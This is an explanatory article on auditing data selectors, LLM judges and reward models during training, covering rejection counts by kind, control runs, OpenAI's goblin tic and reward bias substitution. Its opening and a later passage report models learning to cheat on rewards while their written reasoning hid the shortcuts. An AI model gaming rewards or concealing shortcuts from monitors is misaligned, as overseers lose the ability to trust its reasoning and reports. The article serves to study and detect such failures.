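The experiments fit this picture fairly well, though the formula is only a rough guide to any particular run because training software applies the penalty in different ways. Gadetsky and colleagues used a penalty of 0.001 in all their runs, and several models still collapsed. *Copying Is Not Grounding* gives stronger evidence for a limit on drift. The limit kept copying at its original level, but the model raised its score in other ways.

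A penalty on drift may also make shortcuts harder to see. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with one still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described genuinely solving the problem. This may be because the reasoning contains many more tokens than the shortcut, so a model can keep the penalty low by keeping its original reasoning style. However, models trained without the penalty misbehaved more in other settings.

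## Auditing the selector and the trained model

A developer who looks only at total scores may not notice that a kind of question has been lost or that the judge has been exploited. Finding these problems requires checks before, during and after training, most of which take far fewer resources than the training itself. The table lists the checks in order. Its figures come from the experiments in which Yue and Vance trained models on 750 questions.

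| Step | Cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, score items known to be good and count rejections by kind | 24,000 short answers from the untrained model, and a verdict on each item | Kinds on which the selector is often wrong |
| During training, log the weight that each kind receives | Little computing time, but every item needs a label for its kind | Kinds that get too little training, and penalties on the wrong text |
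| Alongside, train a matched random control and a run with a different selector | About three hours per run on one L4, a modest data-centre chip | Whether a loss comes from which items the selector rejects or only from how many |
| Afterwards, break failures down by kind | Answers to a few thousand fresh questions, with no new training | Gaps in the trained model |
| Test whether a failing ability is lost or withheld | A second attempt at the failed questions | Whether the ability is easy to recover |

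### Counting rejections before training

The first step needs items judged good by some means other than the selector, such as a person's check or a reference answer. The developer runs the selector on these items and counts how many of each kind it rejects. For a token selector, the developer instead measures the share of each kind's tokens that the mask removes.

A judge can reject nearly every right answer on one topic with little effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose 600 of 750 answers are right. One judge wrongly rejects 45 right answers and accepts 30 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 90%. A second judge makes the same errors and also rejects 11 of the 12 right answers about former states, which lowers its accuracy only to about 88.5%.

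| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the truth | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Right answers about former states rejected | 0 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The 11 extra errors lower agreement by 1.5 points. If the 750 answers are a random sample, the margin of error is about two points, so a developer could easily attribute the difference to chance.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance, using a formula of the same form as Goel and colleagues' similarity measure. If 90% of the test answers are right, a judge that approves everything agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time, but its kappa is zero. Kappa is therefore low for a judge that is lenient on every kind of answer, but a narrow blind spot barely lowers it. *Build an expert judge*, a page on Google's Chrome for Developers site, recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 between the experts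 who label the test cases. Both judges in the table would also meet that threshold.

The trained model's total score is a poor guide too. In Yue and Vance's test at the lenient cut, rejecting the twelve answers about former capitals made Llama lose most of that category, but its average reward according to the answer key fell only from 74.1 to 71.4. Three runs with the same grader had differed by as much as 3.4 points, more than this drop.

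Labelling good items by hand is slow, so Yue and Vance instead treated as right every answer that the untrained model gave in at least 31 of 32 samples. About nine in ten of these answers were right. Ranking the kinds of question by the judges' rejections of these answers gave almost the same order as using proper labels. The judges rejected 75% of such answers about former states, compared with 46% of all such answers from Llama and 39% from Qwen. The method can't test kinds of question on which the model's answers vary, and it will mislead on kinds where the model is consistently wrong.

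The verdicts themselves cost little. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (not the paper of the same name by Liu and colleagues) compares ways to reduce bias in judges. Two of the better configurations cost about $0.001 and $0.015 per evaluation, so 750 verdicts would cost about $1 to $11. Each of Yue and Vance's training runs called its judge up to 30,720 times, so checking 750 answers first would add about 2% to that total.

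Soumik found that the judges favored one style over another, usually formatted text over plain prose, much more strongly than they favored whichever answer came first. A developer can test for this style preference by giving the judge the same answer with and without formatting.

### How well the count predicts the loss

Yue and Vance counted rejections by kind on the training questions, then checked which new questions the trained models refused. These are some of the results for Llama at the strict cut, averaged over four judges. They cover only questions that the untrained model reliably answered correctly.

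| Kind of question | Right answers rejected before training | Refused after training | Refused by the random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 62% | 83% | 42% |
| Genre | 61% | 74% | 89% |
| Director | 55% | 73% | 59% |
| Occupation | 50% | 56% | 95% |
| Sport | 31% | 55% | 60% |
| Author | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| Capital | 18% | 87% | 45% |

The rejection count is a fair guide to the loss for the first six kinds of question, but it fails badly on capitals, which had the fewest rejections and the largest loss. Most of the capital questions in training were about familiar countries, whose capitals the judges accepted. The fresh capital questions were mostly about little-known places and former states, so counting rejections under a label as broad as "capital" did not reveal the problem.

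Across ten kinds, the rank correlation between the count and the later refusals was 0.65 at the strict cut, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. At the lenient cut it was 0.14, because the models refused too few of these answers to rank the kinds. The count also didn't predict how much more the judges' models would refuse than the random control did. It therefore works best for choosing which kinds to check in the later steps.

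### Known failures and current guidance

A set of known-good items can reveal only false rejections, so the developer also needs known-bad items to find false acceptances. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes an audit that used both at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products serve millions of teachers. The company uses 21 judges to monitor its products' output, not to train models, but the judges can make the same two kinds of error. At first, only 0.6% of their flags were correct, so a reviewer would have had to read about 170 flags to find one real failure.

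MagicSchool softened the judges' instructions, chose a suitable model for each one and required repeated runs to agree unanimously before raising a flag. It used one set of synthetic cases to measure how often the judges raised flags and a second to check that they still caught severe failures. The share of flags that were correct rose to 49%, and all 21 judges still caught every severe failure. Without the second set, the company couldn't have told whether a judge had become more accurate or just more lenient. But that set covers only the worst failures, so the judges may now miss more of the milder ones.

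Google published its own guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

- *Stability.* Score the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the instructions are ambiguous.
- *Agreement with people.* Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
- *Several judges.* Give each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, to a separate judge, and run at least two different models on the same output.

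These are sensible checks, but as Lagonsin reports them, none counts errors by kind. A judge that makes the same error every time, such as rejecting "Rome", still counts as stable. A judge's scoring criteria may also overlap more than they appear to. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) tests whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on individual criteria, and whether those scores measure different things. Many widely used judges did not follow the scheme they were given, and their scores on supposedly separate criteria often had correlations above 0.93. If a judge's scores for accuracy and tone move together, polished writing may be raising both.

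### Following the weights during training

Some weights don't exist until the run starts, so the developer has to log them as training proceeds. For each kind, the useful number is

share of the update = sum of |w × A| over the kind's tokens / the same sum over all tokens

The bars denote absolute value. Without them, rewards and penalties within a kind could cancel out, and a kind that receives a strong training signal in both directions would appear to receive none. In supervised training, A is 1. Comparing this share with the kind's share of all tokens shows whether the selector gives the kind too little weight. If the selector keeps items at random with known probabilities above zero, inverse-probability weighting can restore the balance, but a kind with no weight needs new data or a new selector.

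In reinforcement learning, the log should also include the judge's acceptance rate for each kind of question and how often the model refuses. It is an early warning if the acceptance rate falls on questions the model used to answer correctly, or rises on a kind of question where independent checks show no improvement.

The log doesn't show whether the weights are right, because a kind of prompt can get its full share of the update even when the judge rewards wrong answers to it and penalises right ones.

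A separate check is which text a penalty reaches. Google's penalty for shortcuts fell on a model's written reasoning by accident, and the model then stopped mentioning many of its shortcuts. Two quick tests before a long run could catch such a mistake:

1. Replace the reasoning in some sample outputs with a blank and score them again. If the penalty is meant to depend only on the final answer, the scores should not change.
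2. Print the multiplier on every token of a few outputs. This shows where the penalty lands, whatever text it is based on.

The second test matters even if the selector never sees the reasoning, because under GRPO a penalty based only on the answer still makes the reasoning before it less likely.

### Control runs

If the trained model refuses many questions of one kind, the selector may have singled that kind out, or it may just have been strict overall. A matched random control separates the two, but the developer has to decide what to match. Yue and Vance matched the trained models' overall refusal rates. They trained 91 models with random rejections at various rates, then compared each judge's model with the three whose refusal rates were closest. Seventeen of the 91 refused nearly everything, so a developer who trains only one control may not be able to use it.

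In these runs, the control redrew its random rejections for every sampled answer, so it might reject an answer in one round and accept it in the next, whereas a judge usually gives the same verdict each time. A control with fixed random rejections, like Yue and Vance's grader with scattered rejections, would resemble a judge more closely.

The run with a different selector answers another question. Some questions are hard for the model, and it would refuse those more often whichever judge trained it. Yue and Vance removed this effect by comparing models trained by two judges, K and J, on questions where only one of the two rejects the right answer. Suppose they refuse these shares of the questions:

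| | Only K rejects the right answer | Only J rejects it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with K | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Model trained with J | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

Both models get the same questions, so question difficulty cancels out. The remaining 23 points reflect the judges' different verdicts. The numbers in the table are invented, but 23 points was the real average at the strict cut, and the result was positive for 43 of 44 pairs of judges. With the judges' ordinary cut of 0.5, the average was only 3 points.

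This comparison can't reveal errors that the two judges share, because those cancel out too. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated. By the same logic, a second selector is most useful to the developer when its errors differ from the first one's.

Control runs take more compute than any other step. Yue and Vance's took only three hours each, but a developer training a very large model can't repeat the whole run several times. The developer could run the controls on a smaller model instead, but this may understate the problem, because judges' rejections spread to new questions more weakly in the smaller models that Yue and Vance tried.

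### Lost or withheld

After training, the developer should test the model on fresh questions of each suspect kind, using questions that the untrained model could answer. Yue and Vance did this with 167 models they had already saved, so the test required no further training. A breakdown by kind also needs more questions than a typical benchmark has. Their regular test set had only five country questions, which were too few to support a conclusion.

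When the model fails on a kind of task, the developer can test whether it still has the ability. If the model says "I don't know", the developer can block those words and see whether it answers correctly, as it did for most of the lost capitals. If it gives wrong answers, the developer can sample many answers and check whether any are right. If none are, brief fine-tuning on a few examples shows how quickly the ability returns. A model that recovers after a handful of examples had probably kept most of what it needed, while one that needs as much data as a new model probably never learned the skill or has lost it.

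A short training run with corrected rewards may be enough to restore an ability that the model is withholding, but a model that never acquired the ability needs to train on the data that the selector removed.

### The goblins

OpenAI carried out many of these steps, in a different order, when goblins, gremlins and other creatures kept appearing in its models' metaphors (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026).

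OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, when it checked for verbal tics after users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked that the check include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further.

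Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI broke them down by kind of response. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". By these figures, the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. In this personality, the model had instructions to use playful language, which explained part of the difference. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was strengthening it.

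OpenAI then examined the selector. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

Comparing outputs for the same task controls for differences between tasks, but the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to encourage. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same output and score it again. OpenAI also doesn't say how much higher the scores were.

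The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it didn't by itself explain why goblins appeared without them. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without those instructions. The rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which suggests that the model had learned a general habit from a reward meant for one setting.

Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the next model could then learn the same habit. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

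OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered the creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI could only add an instruction to suppress them.

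About four months passed between the first measurement and the repair. The breakdown by personality needed only logs of responses, so OpenAI could probably have tried it in November. Checking the reward before training would have been less likely to help, because nobody would have thought to list goblins as a category to check. Comparing which words became more common during training might have found the goblins, since nobody has to name the word in advance.

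### What twelve items can show

Counts for a single kind often rest on very few items. Suppose a judge accepts all 12 good answers of one kind. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of items. For 12 items this is 22%, because a judge that wrongly rejects 22% of good answers still has about a 5% chance of accepting 12 in a row.

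| Items scored, with no errors | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of seeing at least one error if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 72% |
| 30 | 10% | 96% |
| 60 | 5% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost 100% |

A twelve-item test is much better at exposing a severe blind spot than at ruling out a moderate one. If a judge rejects 11 of the 12 items, its true rejection rate is almost certainly above 60%.

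This uncertainty concerns items that the judge hasn't scored. In Yue and Vance's experiment, Llama gave 12 correct answers about former capitals during training, and the judge scored all 12, so the rejection rate among them was known exactly. If possible, a developer should score every training item of a suspect kind instead of a sample.

When a sample is necessary, drawing a separate one for each kind of data helps. A random sample of 750 items includes about 12 from a kind that makes up 1.6% of the data. Getting 60 would take a random sample of 3,750, but a developer with labels for the kinds can pick 60 directly.

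Checking many kinds of answers also produces false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good answers in each of 50 kinds, and the developer scores 12 good answers per kind. There is a 73% chance that at least one kind will show four or more rejections by luck. A suspicious kind therefore needs a second test on fresh items before the developer rebuilds the selector.

### Kinds that nobody has named

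All of these counts depend on a list of kinds, and audits often use a fixed one. The University of Notre Dame's *Can we trust AI to judge?* covers the CALM framework, which tests judges for 12 named biases. A list like that would not have included former states or goblins.

A computer can search for failing groups without a list of groups to check. The simplest approach is to represent each good item by its language-model embedding, cluster the embeddings and look for clusters with high rejection rates. Another is to train a small classifier to predict which good items the selector rejects. If the classifier does better than chance on new items, the rejections follow some pattern, and the items with the highest predicted risk may show what it is. With either method, a person still has to read the flagged items and work out what they have in common.

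Yue and Vance tried something close to the second method. They fitted a simple classifier to the untrained model's internal representation of each training question, with the judge's verdicts as labels, and used it to predict which new questions the trained model would refuse. Given one question the model refused and one it answered, the classifier ranked them correctly 93% of the time. A version fitted without the judge's verdicts was correct 90% of the time. Most of the predictive power came from signs that a question was difficult for the untrained model, and the verdicts consistently added 2 to 4 points. The researchers used the classifier to predict refusals, not to discover new kinds, so it is unclear whether it would have led them to the former states.

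For habits of wording, the developer can compare scores for every word in the vocabulary, as OpenAI did for two words:

effect of a word = average score of outputs with the word − average score of outputs for the same task without it

Testing 50,000 words with a 5% false positive rate would make about 2,500 harmless words appear to have an effect. Searching one half of the data and confirming the findings on the other half removes most of these. Words that also became more common during training deserve attention first.

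When experts disagree too often, Chrome for Developers recommends grouping and reviewing the samples on which they differed. An auditor could do the same with two judges, but this would miss the errors both judges share.

Even when someone has named a kind of question to check, they may have drawn its boundaries wrongly. Before writing their test on former states, Yue and Vance tried the remaining capital questions in PopQA, most of them about little-known places that still exist. Models trained with the strict Qwen3.5 judge refused many of these too. The Qwen model refused 61% of the questions it had known the answers to, compared with 17% in the random control, and Llama refused 80%, compared with 63%. The judge's errors seem to extend to the capital of anything that isn't a familiar present-day country, so correcting only its verdicts on former states would have fixed just part of the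 problem.

### When a repair moves the problem

Repairing a bias found in an audit can cause a different failure. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this *reward bias substitution* in their paper of the same name. Reward models often have several related biases. If a repair removes the reward for one of them, training may push the model towards the others instead.

Their main experiment used a small Llama and a reward model that scored its answers. To discourage long answers, they subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens. They trained four models at each of three penalty strengths, and these are the averages for no penalty and the strongest:

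| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

With the penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

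Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes up space, so a length penalty discourages it, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers. The rise in confidence is small, though, and shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work out a fact. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 15-point drop in accuracy comes from each effect.

Length is also related to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the question. A penalty on length could therefore favour flattery, although the penalty in the main experiment did not measurably increase it.

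### Why a fixed set of outputs can't settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues sort the results of a repair by what happens to the true quality of the model's answers and to its other biases:

| True quality | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Clean success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

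They then prove that no score computed on a fixed set of outputs can reliably distinguish a clean success from a success with a side effect, a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every output in the set. This is because a fixed set shows how the reward scores those outputs, but the result of training also depends on what the model tends to write.

A simplified example illustrates this. Suppose a reward gives 2 points for a long answer and 1 for an overconfident one, and a repair removes the points for length. On a fixed audit set with equal numbers of every combination, the link between length and reward disappears. Now two developers use the repaired reward with different starting models. Half of each model's answers are long and measured. The other half are short, but model A's short answers are measured and model B's are overconfident. Let the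 true quality be 1.0 for a short measured answer, 0.8 for a long measured one and 0.3 for a short overconfident one. The formula for a model trained with a penalty on drift, with β set to 1, then gives:

| | Long answers | Overconfident answers | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original reward | 88% | 0% | 0.82 |
| Model A, repaired reward | 50% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Model B, original reward | 73% | 27% | 0.67 |
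| Model B, repaired reward | 27% | 73% | 0.43 |

The repair improves model A and damages model B, but the audit gives identical results for both because it uses the same outputs, reward and repair. Only the starting model differs, and the proof also relies on this difference.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. It concerns rewards in training with a penalty on drift, so it doesn't directly cover masks. But it means that even a careful count of errors on known items before training can't guarantee what the trained model will do.

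According to a second theorem, an auditor can always identify which of the results has occurred by comparing outputs from a model trained with the original reward and one trained with the repaired reward, measuring both true quality and every other bias on a list. In practice, true quality is hard to measure on open-ended tasks. The guarantee also covers only the listed biases, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that pressure could still move to a bias that nobody is measuring.

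Best-of-N selection can sometimes replace a full training run as a test, and it uses less compute. The model writes N answers to each question, and the answer with the highest reward is selected. The selected answers show what the reward favours among answers the model already writes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using either this test or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families, and measuring length, confidence and flattery each time.

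Their own use of best-of-N shows the kind of problem it can detect. They tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general requests, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, the four most recent reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had taken. Best-of-N and GRPO both compare answers to the same request, so the second result is the one that matters for training. With one reward model, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points after the correction.

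Few researchers have run such tests in full. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others measured the trained or selected outputs and found an improvement, but did not report the effect on a stated list of other biases. None of the 30 had enough evidence to show a clean success.
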